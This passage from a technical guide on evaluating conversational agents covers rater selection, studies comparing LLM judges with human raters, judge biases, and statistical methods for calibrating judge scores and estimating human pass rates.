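Requiring native speakers makes most sense when the experiment measures naturalness, humour or politeness for an audience of native speakers. The requirement is harder to justify for task success or factual consistency, where raters may need only intermediate or advanced proficiency and enough time.

Requiring native speakers doesn't guarantee reliable scores. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), three people rated 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India. A linguist and a native speaker who researches the language agreed well, with a kappa of 0.67. A native speaker without training agreed with the linguist at only 0.13 for adequacy and 0.11 for fluency, and with the researcher at close to zero. This was a single untrained person, but the result suggests that being a native speaker doesn't by itself teach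 someone how to use a rating scale.

Training doesn't always make raters agree much more. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compared translators with non-translators as raters. For English to German, the translators agreed with each other more (kappa 0.326 against 0.266), but for English to Russian, agreement was almost identical in the two groups (0.239 against 0.238).

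Native speakers can also be biased, especially when they rate speech. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, researchers tried to bias teachers of German against learners, then had them rate the learners' recordings. Non-native speakers still gave favourable ratings on all five measures. Native speakers did so only for intonation and flow, and marked the learners down for accent, comprehensibility and pronunciation. Ishikawa (2023), who studied the assessment of spoken English, also questions relying on native speakers alone and recommends a wider variety of raters. These findings are relevant to experiments that test voice agents with different accents.

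The choice of raters should also depend on who will use the agent. English has more second-language than first-language speakers, so many agents that work in English will mostly talk to people who learned it later. Native speakers might enjoy an agent that says "crash out" and "delulu", two of the expressions that Rudinger and colleagues tested, even if its users don't understand them. For such an agent, second-language raters are a sample of the intended audience, so their lower clarity scores would be a valid finding.

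Recruitment rules vary in how much they show about raters' language ability. *IndicTalk* (2026), a collection of conversations in Indian languages, used graduate students who were "native or highly proficient" to rate qualities including fluency and the naturalness of mixing languages. This rule groups native speakers with highly proficient ones, who might judge those qualities differently. SpokenUS accepted three years' residence in an English-speaking country, which measures exposure to the language but not skill.

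Testing raters is more informative. *MENLO* (2025), a project on native-like quality in 47 languages, required all annotators from an outside company to pass a fluency certification, wherever they lived. The researchers gave the experts they hired directly a 30-minute interview in the relevant language. An interview may be too expensive for a small experiment, but a short vocabulary test takes only a few minutes.

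Self-reported proficiency is even easier to collect, and *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defends it as generally adequate. The study used mostly non-native speakers to annotate English and describes them unusually clearly. Of the 21 people whose work the researchers kept, 7 were native speakers of Italian, 5 of German and one of both, and 8 had other or mixed backgrounds. On average, they had started learning English before they were 8. These details help readers judge whether such people would notice an unnatural phrase, which would be harder if the study had described them only as "fluent in English". In a dialogue experiment, the researchers could also publish each agent's average score by raters' first language to show whether the groups prefer the same agent.

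## Studies comparing LLM judges with human raters

Human scores vary with the scale, the time allowed and the rater's language, so even a flawless LLM judge would often disagree with any one rater. How often it disagrees depends on how reliable the raters are.

### The human ceiling

Suppose a conversation's true score is the average that an unlimited number of suitable raters would give it. If a judge's scores correlate with the true scores at c, and a single rater has a reliability of r₁, the judge's expected correlation with that rater is

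correlation with one rater = c × √r₁

If a single human rater's scores have a reliability of 0.25, a perfect judge (c = 1) correlates with that rater at only 0.5. Two such raters correlate with each other at 0.25, because both are noisy. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, simply because it is less noisy.

The same formula shows that matching human agreement is an easy test when reliability is low. With a reliability of 0.25, a judge needs a c of only 0.5 to match it, so its scores could leave three quarters of the variance in true quality unexplained. With a reliability of 0.8, it needs a c of 0.89. Averaging over raters raises the highest correlation a judge can reach. Nine raters with a reliability of 0.25 each have a combined reliability of 0.75, and a perfect judge would correlate with their average at 0.87. The formula is exact only for correlations,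 but it gives a rough idea of what to expect from alpha or kappa.

### Planted faults

In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and LLM judges notice when an assistant departs from its script. For example, an assistant that books apartment viewings might have to ask for the customer's name and then which apartment they want to see. The researchers generated 2,134 conversations between two LLM agents in which the assistant followed its script. They then re-ran each conversation with the same random seed, so that it began the same way, and at a chosen turn gave the assistant a new instruction, such as to skip steps or pursue a different goal. They made 16 altered versions of each conversation, for a total of 36,278 conversations including the originals.

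Thirty volunteers judged 428 of the conversations. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the assistant followed its steps, before learning how the researchers had made that conversation. The researchers then showed them an instruction, sometimes a decoy that the assistant had never received, and asked whether the assistant had carried it out. The volunteers said it had carried out 91% of the real instructions, but only 8% of the decoys shown with unaltered conversations.

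To choose a judge, Burdisso and colleagues compared 13 set-ups of five open models on three of the tasks in the human study. Gemma4-31B performed best, but they excluded it because it had written the conversations, and chose Qwen3.6-35B instead. They then tested Qwen3.6-35B on the other two tasks. The comparison with human raters uses 25 test conversations that had more than one rater.

| Question | Judge and person | Two people |
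|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant carry out the instruction? (AC1) | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| How well did it follow its steps? (alpha) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| At which turn did the change start? (alpha) | 0.82 | 0.89 |

AC1 corrects for chance like kappa, but doesn't drop sharply when nearly all the answers are the same. For the rating, 0.70 is close to the square root of 0.48 (0.69), so the judge did about as well as this test can show. But the test covered only 25 conversations, and the confidence interval for the 0.59 is wide, from 0.28 to 0.86.

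Across the whole collection, the judge rated an unaltered conversation above an altered one 96% of the time. When the same person rated both conversations, they did so 94% of the time. Both rates are close to perfect, but most of the differences were large. Excluding the mildest kind of alteration, the judge gave the unaltered conversations an average of 97 and the altered ones between 11 and 53, depending on how early the change came. When people rated two altered conversations of these kinds, they rated the one with the later change higher only 80% of the time.

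The judge's mistakes also came in the subtler cases. It confirmed 84% of the real instructions, and many of its misses were conversations where the assistant had switched to a closely related task, such as searching for hotels instead of booking one.

### Finished tasks and good conversations

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents that answer requests by calling online services, such as a sports database. Each of its 2,620 conversations contains three requests, the first of which is deliberately vague. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, agreed with human annotators on whether the agent had fully resolved a request with a kappa of 0.68. Their agreement on five aspects of dialogue quality, including relevance and efficiency, had a weighted kappa of 0.53.

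The difference is probably larger than it looks, because weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no question. With five levels and quadratic weights, being one level off counts a sixteenth as much as being four levels off. The main text doesn't include the number of conversations that people checked or how well they agreed with each other, so 0.53 could be close to the level of agreement between people or well below it.

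Similarly, GPT-4 matched human raters better on goal completion than on believability in SOTOPIA. The choice between measuring task success and dialogue quality matters because the agents with the best conversations in *ToolTurns* were often not the ones that completed their tasks. The rankings of nine agents on these two measures had a correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini ranked first for dialogue quality and eighth for task success. In one conversation, it scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality but failed all three requests.

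### Group chats

LLM judges failed most clearly in a study of casual conversation. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, had six models write chats between three characters on 10 topics, from planning a heist to collecting stamps. Each chat had 12 turns of up to about 20 words. Eight graduate students compared pairs of chats and chose which was more natural, more engaging and better overall, or declared a tie. Three LLM judges did the same.

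| Overall preference | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Not given | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and people | 49.3% | 0.175 |
| GPT-5.2 and people | 47.3% | 0.140 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and people | 46.0% | 0.113 |
| Two LLM judges | Not given | 0.68 |

Samanta and colleagues give the number of comparisons as both 319 and 150. Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 150 comparisons over 10 topics, so 319 is probably the number of human judgements. With samples of this size, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, so the gap between people and the best LLM judge could be partly due to chance.

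There were three possible answers, and the kappas imply that chance agreement was about 39%, so the paper isn't quite right to describe the judges' exact agreement with people as no better than a coin toss. People declared a tie in 21% of comparisons and the judges almost never did, so the judges could not have agreed with people more than about 79% of the time. When people picked a winner, the judges picked the same one about 58% to 62% of the time, which is slightly better than chance.

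The models' win rates are stronger evidence than the kappas that the LLM judges and human raters disagree. GPT-5.1 won 44% of its comparisons according to human raters, but 86%, 96% and 100% according to the three judges. Ties don't count as wins, which lowers the human figure a little but can't explain a gap this large.

### Position, length and self-preference

A judge has a position bias if its choice depends on which conversation it reads first. Suppose two agents are equally good, and a judge picks the first conversation in 30% of pairs regardless of content and chooses at random in the rest. The agent that always comes first will win 65% of the time. Experimenters can correct for this by running every pair twice with the order swapped. If the verdict changes, the judge has shown no real preference, and they can count the pair as a tie.

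Samanta and colleagues swapped the order, but they also counted a win if a judge chose the same model in most of three runs. This rule can turn an inconsistent verdict into a win. It may be one reason their results have so few ties, although they instructed the judges to consider a tie when the conversations were close.

Length bias is harder to isolate because longer replies may be better. Smith and colleagues found that people also favoured longer replies when reading conversations side by side. A judge's preference for length is therefore a bias only to the extent that it exceeds human raters' preference. A direct test would be to pad a reply without adding content and compare how much the judge's score and human scores change.

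In the group chats, the average length of a model's turns accounted for between 51% and 94% of the variation in its win rate, depending on the judge, even though the prompt included an instruction not to be biased by length. But the figures come from only six models, and Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate length from other stylistic features, such as formality.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model family. A high score for a related model isn't enough to show it, since that model may be good, so the score must be compared with those that other judges and people give the same text. GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5.1 a perfect record, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it 96%, so the perfect record isn't enough to show self-preference. Gemini 3 Flash probably did favour its own family, because it gave chats by Gemini 3 Pro an 84% win rate, against 70% and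 40% from the other judges and 46% from people. Llama 3.3 showed no such tendency, giving its own chats 38% when people gave them 36%.

The main problem was that all three judges favoured GPT-5.1's style, and choosing a judge from another family would not have fixed it. Samanta and colleagues tested this by replacing one of three Llama characters with a GPT-5.1 character. On all 10 topics, both judges in this test preferred the mixed chat to the all-Llama chat, and the all-GPT chat to the mixed one. People were almost evenly split in both comparisons, although the percentages suggest there were only 24 human judgements in the first and 21 in the second.

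They then randomly shuffled the turns of the GPT-5.1 chats, so that replies no longer followed the messages they answered, and compared these chats with intact ones by Qwen 3 30B. Both judges preferred the shuffled chats on all 10 topics.

This is alarming for anyone who wants to measure coherence, but Qwen 3 30B was a weak opponent. Human raters preferred it in only 18% of its comparisons, and the LLM judges in 14% to 20%. The LLM judges may have detected the disorder and still preferred the shuffled chats. Human raters might have agreed, but they were not asked to judge them. Comparing each GPT-5.1 chat with its own shuffled version would be a cleaner test, because only the order would differ.

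An LLM judge's biases do more damage when researchers use its scores to train a model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. An LLM judge rewarded predictions that matched the meaning of the real line and included all its information. The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two people then compared predictions with the real lines in a blind test of 100 samples. They chose the untrained model's predictions over the real lines 36.5% of the time and never chose the trained model's, which had become wordy and full of needless affirmations. The judge had only three billion parameters, so a stronger one might give such predictions lower scores.

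### Which measures track people in voice calls

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), by Singh, Purwar and Srivastava of the software company Sprinklr, compared human ratings with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 customer service calls, 120 for a retailer and 122 for a telecom company. Three trained annotators scored each call using the same definitions as the LLM judges, typically taking 24 to 36 minutes per call.

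The table shows some of the average scores. The human column comes from one of the three annotators, whom Singh and colleagues used as the standard.

| Measure | Telecom: human / GPT-4.1 / GPT-5 | Retail: human / GPT-4.1 / GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.99 |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 1.00 / 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.97 / 0.99 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.99 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.51 / 0.43 |
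| Reaching the goal after a speech recognition error | 0.05 / 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.46 |
| User experience | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.45 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 / 0.42 / 0.93 | 2.51 / 1.88 / 2.02 |

The LLM judges' scores were close to the human raters' on turn efficiency and on whether the agent confirmed details when it should have. The judges scored user experience about twice as high as the human raters did. Their counts of recovery turns in the telecom calls can't be right, because both averages are below 1 and recovering from an error takes at least one turn by definition.

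The biggest gap is in telecom safety, and Singh and colleagues attribute it to an ambiguous rubric. When a customer has a locked SIM card, transferring the call to a person is the safe choice. The judges sometimes credited the agent for this and sometimes marked it down for not finishing the task. A clearer rubric might fix much of the problem, though it would not fix a difference in taste.

Similar averages don't prove that a judge and a person agree about individual calls. If a person scores four calls 1, 0, 1 and 0 and a judge scores them 0, 1, 0 and 1, both average 0.5 but they disagree every time. The study's correlations don't prove agreement on individual calls either, because they compare average scores for each measure instead of scores for each call. For the retail calls, the correlations between human and judge averages are 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but they depend heavily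 on the number of recovery turns, which is much larger than the other scores. Without that measure, the correlations calculated from the published averages are about 0.70 and 0.76.

Agreement between the annotators is also reported only for averages. Excluding recovery turns, the standard annotator's averages correlated at 0.90 and 0.98 with those of the other two. One annotator's retail averages were identical on every measure across three different sets of 40 calls, which is very unlikely if that person scored each set separately.

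### Missed problems in six languages

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) collected chats between LLM "users" and chatbots in English, Chinese, French, Portuguese, German and Spanish. The chats were written directly in each language, not translated from English. Language professionals read 100 chats per language, marked whether the chatbot had shown each of eight problems, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. German and Spanish had only one annotator each. In the other four languages, agreement between the two annotators on the overall score (alpha) ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English.

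Six LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 then followed the same guidelines. Their rank correlations with the human overall scores ranged from 0.30 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.47 for GPT-4.1. A perfect judge would reach only about 0.5 to 0.7 against one annotator by the ceiling formula, so GPT-4.1's result is better than it looks.

The judges were much worse at finding specific problems. Mendonça and colleagues calculated two F1 scores for each problem, one for chats that had it and one for chats that did not. For a lack of empathy or common sense, the weakest judges scored above 0.95 on chats without the problem and below 0.20 on chats with it. For example, if 10 of 100 chats lack empathy and a judge flags one of those 10 and no others, it is right about 91 chats, and its F1 scores are 0.95 for chats without the problem and 0.18 for chats with it.

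Even the best LLM judges stayed below 0.4 on chats that lacked empathy or common sense or contained irrelevant replies. Human raters agreed with each other considerably more on these problems, so vague definitions can't fully explain the judges' results. In one English chat, a user who was sad about the decline of organised religion asked why it was happening. The chatbot sympathised and suggested other forms of spirituality. The human annotator gave the conversation 3.5 because the chatbot hadn't answered the question, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 5.

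GPT-4.1 had an advantage in this test. Mendonça and colleagues used it to choose which chats people would annotate, so the collection contains more of the problems that GPT-4.1 can find. Other judges might have scored better on chats picked at random, and all six might have missed more problems.

### Stable scores and expert opinion

LLMs choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give the same conversation a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next. Repeating the run measures this instability. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares this instability with how well the judges agree with experts, using 18 counselling sessions in Japanese in which AI played both counsellor and client. Of 15 counselling experts, 8 to 10 rated each session from 1 to 5 on overall quality and four specific qualities, such as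 empathy. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each scored every session three times.

The LLM judges' run-to-run intraclass correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.96. A single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 for four of the five scores, and only 0.03 for how well the counsellor handled the client's reasons for not changing. These figures don't show that the judges were more trustworthy than the experts, because three runs of one model are like three ratings by the same person and repeat any systematic error in the model's ratings.

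The counsellor was a model given a one-line prompt in six sessions and a structured prompt in another six. The structured prompt told it to reflect the client's words twice before each question.

| Scorer | One-line prompt | Structured prompt | Run-to-run ICC, all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 0.82 |
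| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 0.81 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured prompt. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred the other prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated the two about the same. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash, the least stable judge, ranked the prompts in the same order as the experts, and its average scores for both were close to the maximum. An experimenter who relied on GPT-5.5 would have chosen the prompt the experts rated lower, and running the judge a hundred times would have made that choice look more certain.

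The judges did better with a more specific question. On partnership (how collaborative the counsellor is), all four rated the structured prompt higher, as the experts did. Claude Opus 4.8 gave averages of 2.00 for the other prompt and 3.19 for the structured one, very close to the experts' 2.09 and 3.20. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a run-to-run correlation of 0.95 on partnership, but its averages were 1.50 and 4.42, a difference more than twice as large as the experts'.

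In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while experts complained about shallow reflection of emotions and too much direction. The sessions may also have been a poor test of some skills. Experts rated the simulated clients' naturalness at 4.65 out of 10 on average and found that the clients hardly ever resisted the counsellor, which may be why the experts agreed so little on how well the counsellor handled resistance.

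### Why the results range from near-perfect to poor

| Study | Judges | Material and raters | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burdisso and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | 25 conversations, 2–3 raters each | Alpha 0.70 for rating | Alpha 0.48 |
| Gholami and colleagues | gpt-oss | Not in the main text | Kappa 0.68 for success; weighted kappa 0.53 for quality | Not in the main text |
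| Mendonça and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4.1 and o3 | 600 chats, 1–2 raters each | Rank correlation 0.30–0.47 | Alpha 0.26–0.47 |
| Samanta and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 | 150 pairs of chats, 8 raters in all | Kappa 0.11–0.18 | Kappa 0.29 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | 18 sessions, 8–10 experts each | Average distance 0.60–1.21 points | Single-expert ICC 0.03–0.26 |
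| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 242 calls, 3 raters each | Averages only | Averages only |

LLM judges get their strongest results on questions that the transcript can answer. Burdisso and colleagues knew which instruction they had planted and where, and a judge can check whether an agent found the right game in a sports database. Naturalness can't be checked this way, so human raters have to rely on their own sense of how people talk. An LLM judge trained to produce helpful answers may apply a different standard.

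A judge's accuracy also depends on how much the conversations differ in quality. Suppose a judge's scores on a 100-point scale have a random error with a standard deviation of 20. It will correctly order two conversations 98% of the time if their true scores are 60 points apart, but only 57% of the time if they are 5 points apart. The same judge could therefore look excellent at telling unaltered conversations from sabotaged ones and nearly useless at comparing two good agents. In the group chats, five of the six models had human win rates between 36% and 46%, so most comparisons were close.

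As with human ratings, averaging over many dialogues removes most of a judge's random error, so system averages are more reliable than scores for single dialogues. But averaging doesn't remove a bias towards one agent's style. If a judge adds 0.4 points whenever an agent is wordy, the wordy agent's average will still be 0.4 points too high after 10,000 dialogues. The group-chat judges and the counselling judges had this kind of bias, and their averages were as misleading as their individual scores.

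### When people disagree for good reasons

Human raters can be a poor standard for evaluating LLM judges. A single counselling expert's scores were mostly noise, and the students who read the group chats agreed with each other only modestly. When a judge's correlation with such raters is low, it is partly because the raters are unreliable.

However, random noise in the human ratings can't explain a consistent difference in one direction. On average, the four LLM judges of counselling sessions gave overall scores 1.17 to 1.93 points above the experts', and random errors by 8 to 10 experts per session would largely have cancelled out. Noise also wouldn't make people rate GPT-5.1 near the middle while three judges rated it far above everything else.

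Some disagreement among raters is also legitimate. Mendonça and colleagues interviewed several of their annotators and found that the disagreements were matters of personal opinion. For example, raters may differ on whether a chatbot's joke about a lost pet is comforting or cold. If three of five raters call it cold and the researcher keeps only the majority answer, an LLM judge that calls it comforting is marked wrong, even though two raters agree with it.

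Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested the newer judges GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026 on nine collections of human ratings, four of them from dialogues with older chatbots. They shuffled the order of the answer options to guard against position bias. For comparison, they scored each human rater against the average of the other raters, rounded to a whole level.

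| Collection | Exact match: judges | Exact match: one rater | Weighted kappa: judges | Weighted kappa: one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED, whole dialogues | 47–57% | 65% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| FED, single turns | 58–61% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| USR, Topical-Chat replies | 59–66% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, PersonaChat replies | 58–61% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges' average weighted kappas include a fourth system, Jev, a fast classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The judges did about as well as a single rater or slightly better on weighted kappa, but clearly worse on exact match for whole dialogues and PersonaChat replies. One likely reason is that they gave lower scores than the raters on three of the four dialogue collections, which reduces exact matches but has less effect on weighted kappa. The counselling judges were too generous, so experimenters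 can't assume LLM judges are always lenient or always harsh.

The comparison slightly favored the LLM judges, because each judge was compared with an average that included one more rating than the average used for each human rater, and an average of more ratings is less noisy. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite work showing that uncertain labels can make a machine look as good as a person, which is consistent with the ceiling formula.

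How researchers round their labels can decide whether a judge looks biased. In a collection of learners' essays, almost half of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels. Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, scored the essays 0.46 levels too low when the researchers rounded these averages up, 0.23 too low when they didn't round, and almost exactly right when they rounded down.

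The systems also made the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven collections, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But of the 72 errors on collections with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that were outvoted. This is less likely for the other 10, because all the raters had given the same answer.

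Combining several judges does little to correct errors they share. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median of the judges' scores was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. The main test used fast, cheaper models as judges, but asking them to reason for longer or using each company's more expensive model did not change the pattern. The study did not test flagship models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

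Reporting a judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed conversations shows where the judge contradicts every rater and where it agrees with some raters against others. It doesn't show whether the raters disagreed because they hold different views or because some were careless or confused. To find out, an experimenter could ask the same raters to score the disputed conversations again a few weeks later. Careless or confused raters will often change their scores, while raters who hold different views will mostly repeat them. If the raters do hold different views, the experimenter can compare the judge with each group instead of with an average that may represent nobody's opinion.

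## Statistical methods for calibrating judge scores

An LLM judge that scores too high can still be useful if experimenters use a calibration set to find out by how much. They may want each judge score to mean roughly what a human score means, or they may want to estimate the average score people would have given. A method that suits one aim can be a poor choice for the other.

### Putting judge scores on the human scale

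Züfle and colleagues wanted to make scores from different judges comparable. They used 1,636 of the CANDOR conversations and turned each conversation's survey answers into a success score. Four models then judged the conversations from recordings or transcripts, with no training for the task.

The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the participants' scores. The judges did much better on extreme cases. When the researchers paired 91 very successful conversations with 35 unsuccessful ones, each model's best set-up gave the better conversation the higher score in 87% to 94% of pairs. But always choosing the longer transcript was right for 83% of these pairs. On 1,000 more typical pairs, the best judge was right for 66%, and choosing the longer transcript was right for 61%.

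The judges could also compare two conversations directly, which needs no shared scale, but this worked no better overall than scoring them separately. Two models chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, and some models could not process two conversations of 25 minutes or more at once. Züfle and colleagues therefore kept the separate scores and looked for a way to convert them.

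They recommend matching the judge's mean and standard deviation (SD) to the raters':

calibrated score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (raw score − judge mean)

Suppose a judge's scores on a calibration set average 8.2 out of 10 with an SD of 0.6, while human scores average 6.5 with an SD of 1.2. A raw score of 8.8 is one SD above the judge's mean, so it becomes one SD above the human mean:

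6.5 + (1.2 / 0.6) × (8.8 − 8.2) = 7.7

Another method chooses the straight line that minimises the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores. For two lists of equal length, this distance is the average gap between scores when both lists are sorted and paired in order. If a judge gives 8, 8 and 9 and people give 5, 7 and 8, the gaps are 3, 1 and 1, and the distance is about 1.7.

The table shows the average distance on conversations outside the calibration set. Züfle and colleagues searched for calibration sets that worked well for the other judges.

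| Method | 8 conversations | 32 conversations | 128 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Least-squares line | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mean and SD matching | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wasserstein fitting | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

They settled on 32 conversations as a compromise between noise and labelling cost. The search helped most with small sets. With 8 conversations chosen at random, mean and SD matching reduced the distance only to 0.64, and Wasserstein fitting didn't reduce it at all.

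The Wasserstein distance ignores which conversation each score belongs to. A judge that randomly shuffled the human scores among the conversations would have a distance of zero. So even when the distance is small, people might not give the example conversation a score near 7.7.

If the judge's correlation with people is only 0.3, the best linear prediction for that conversation is 6.5 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.6, or about 6.9. This method has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.14 points. Mean and SD matching has a typical error of 1.42, worse than the 1.2 from giving every conversation a 6.5. Matching is worse than giving every conversation the mean human score whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

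The drawback of predictions is that they bunch around the average, with an SD of only 0.36 in the example. If the scores follow a bell curve, people would score about 20% of conversations above 7.5, but almost none of the predictions would be that high. Mean and SD matching is therefore better for showing how widely quality varies, while prediction gives a better estimate of how people would score a single conversation.

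### Why the ranking stays the same

Converting scores with a rising straight line never changes their order. The judge's scores of 8.8 and 8.2 become 7.7 and 6.5, so the first conversation still scores higher, even if people prefer the second.

*Quantiles, Not Points* compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets of 5-point ratings, one of them from multi-turn dialogue. Quantile matching did best overall. It converts a score at, for example, the judge's 70th percentile into the score at the raters' 70th percentile, so it can also correct for differences in the shape of the two score distributions. Fourteen of the methods gave significantly better scores than the raw judge, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

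Züfle and colleagues also tested their calibration on 200 calls from Voice Arena. In each call, a person asked one of four AI systems or a human agent to book a flight for two people or reschedule one passenger. Raters compared the calls in pairs on whether the agent completed the task and how human it sounded.

After calibration on CANDOR, the judges used much more similar scales. Mean and standard deviation matching reduced the average distance between different judges' overall success scores from 1.44 to 0.29. This figure doesn't measure how closely the judges' scores match people's.

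On task success, individual raters agreed with the other raters 84.2% of the time. The best judge agreed with the majority on 64.7% of pairs, about the same as always choosing the shorter call (65.0%). The longer conversation was usually the better one in CANDOR, so the relationship between length and quality was reversed in the new calls, and calibration can't make a judge use the right clues.

### Estimating the human pass rate

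Experimenters often need only the share of an agent's dialogues that people would pass, not accurate scores for each one. In that share, the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out, and experimenters can use a calibration set to correct the remaining error.

Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 1,000 dialogues. The judge and human raters also both score a random sample of 200 other dialogues from the same experiment.

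| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 32 | 140 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Human raters passed 60% of the 200 dialogues, and the judge passed 70%. The judge's sensitivity is the share of human passes that it also passes, which is 108/120, or 0.9. Its specificity is the share of human failures that it also fails, which is 48/80, or 0.6.

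Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. The judge's passes include most of the dialogues that people would pass and some of those they would fail:

judge pass rate = sensitivity × human pass rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − human pass rate)

With *h* for the human pass rate, this gives 0.70 = 0.9*h* + 0.4(1 − *h*), so *h* is 0.60. The general solution is

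human pass rate = (judge pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the older correction. It subtracts the average gap between the judge and people in the calibration set from the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 dialogues:

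0.70 − (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.60

The two estimates are the same, but they aren't equally precise. For the sensitivity-specificity correction, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + h² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *n* dialogues, q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human passes and failures in the calibration set. In the example, the variance is (0.00021 + 0.00027 + 0.00048) / 0.25, or 0.00384, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±12 points. Much of that width comes from the denominator, because dividing by 0.25 quadruples the variance.

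For prediction-powered inference, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the gap between judge and people)/m

where *m* is the size of the calibration set. The gap is 1 for 32 dialogues, −1 for 12 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 44/200 − 0.1², or 0.21. The total is 0.21/1,000 + 0.21/200, or 0.00126, and the interval is ±7.0 points. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples, this method is always more precise than the sensitivity-specificity correction unless the judge is perfect.

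However, the 200 human labels give an interval of ±6.8 on their own. Adding 1,000 judge scores made the estimate slightly less precise.

The problem is that this version of the method counts a pass from the judge as if it were a pass from a person. In the calibration set, people passed 77% of the dialogues that the judge passed and 20% of those that it failed. A pass from the judge therefore raises the chance of a human pass by 57 percentage points, not 100. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives the judge a weight, λ:

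estimate = human pass rate on the 200 + λ × (judge pass rate on the 1,000 − judge pass rate on the 200)

The best weight is 0.57 × 1,000/1,200, or about 0.48. The factor 1,000/1,200 allows for noise in the judge's pass rate on the 200 calibration dialogues. The estimate is still 60%, because the judge passed 70% of each set. If it had passed 75% of the 1,000, the estimate would have risen to 62.4%.

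| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores, uncorrected | 70% | ±2.8 |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 60% | ±12.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 60% | ±7.0 |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 60% | ±5.9 |

The uncorrected judge has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval leaves out the human pass rate.

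Chen and colleagues extend the approach to rating scales by replacing each judge score with the average human score for conversations that received it. Suppose 20% of the judge's scores are 3, 50% are 4 and 30% are 5, for an average of 4.1. If the human scores for those three groups average 2.8, 3.4 and 4.4, the estimated human average is about 3.6. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, this method was more precise than using a single weight when the relationship between judge and human scores was not linear.

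### How many human labels a judge saves

The gain from the tuned method depends on the correlation between judge and human scores, ρ. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses this formula:

effective number of human labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

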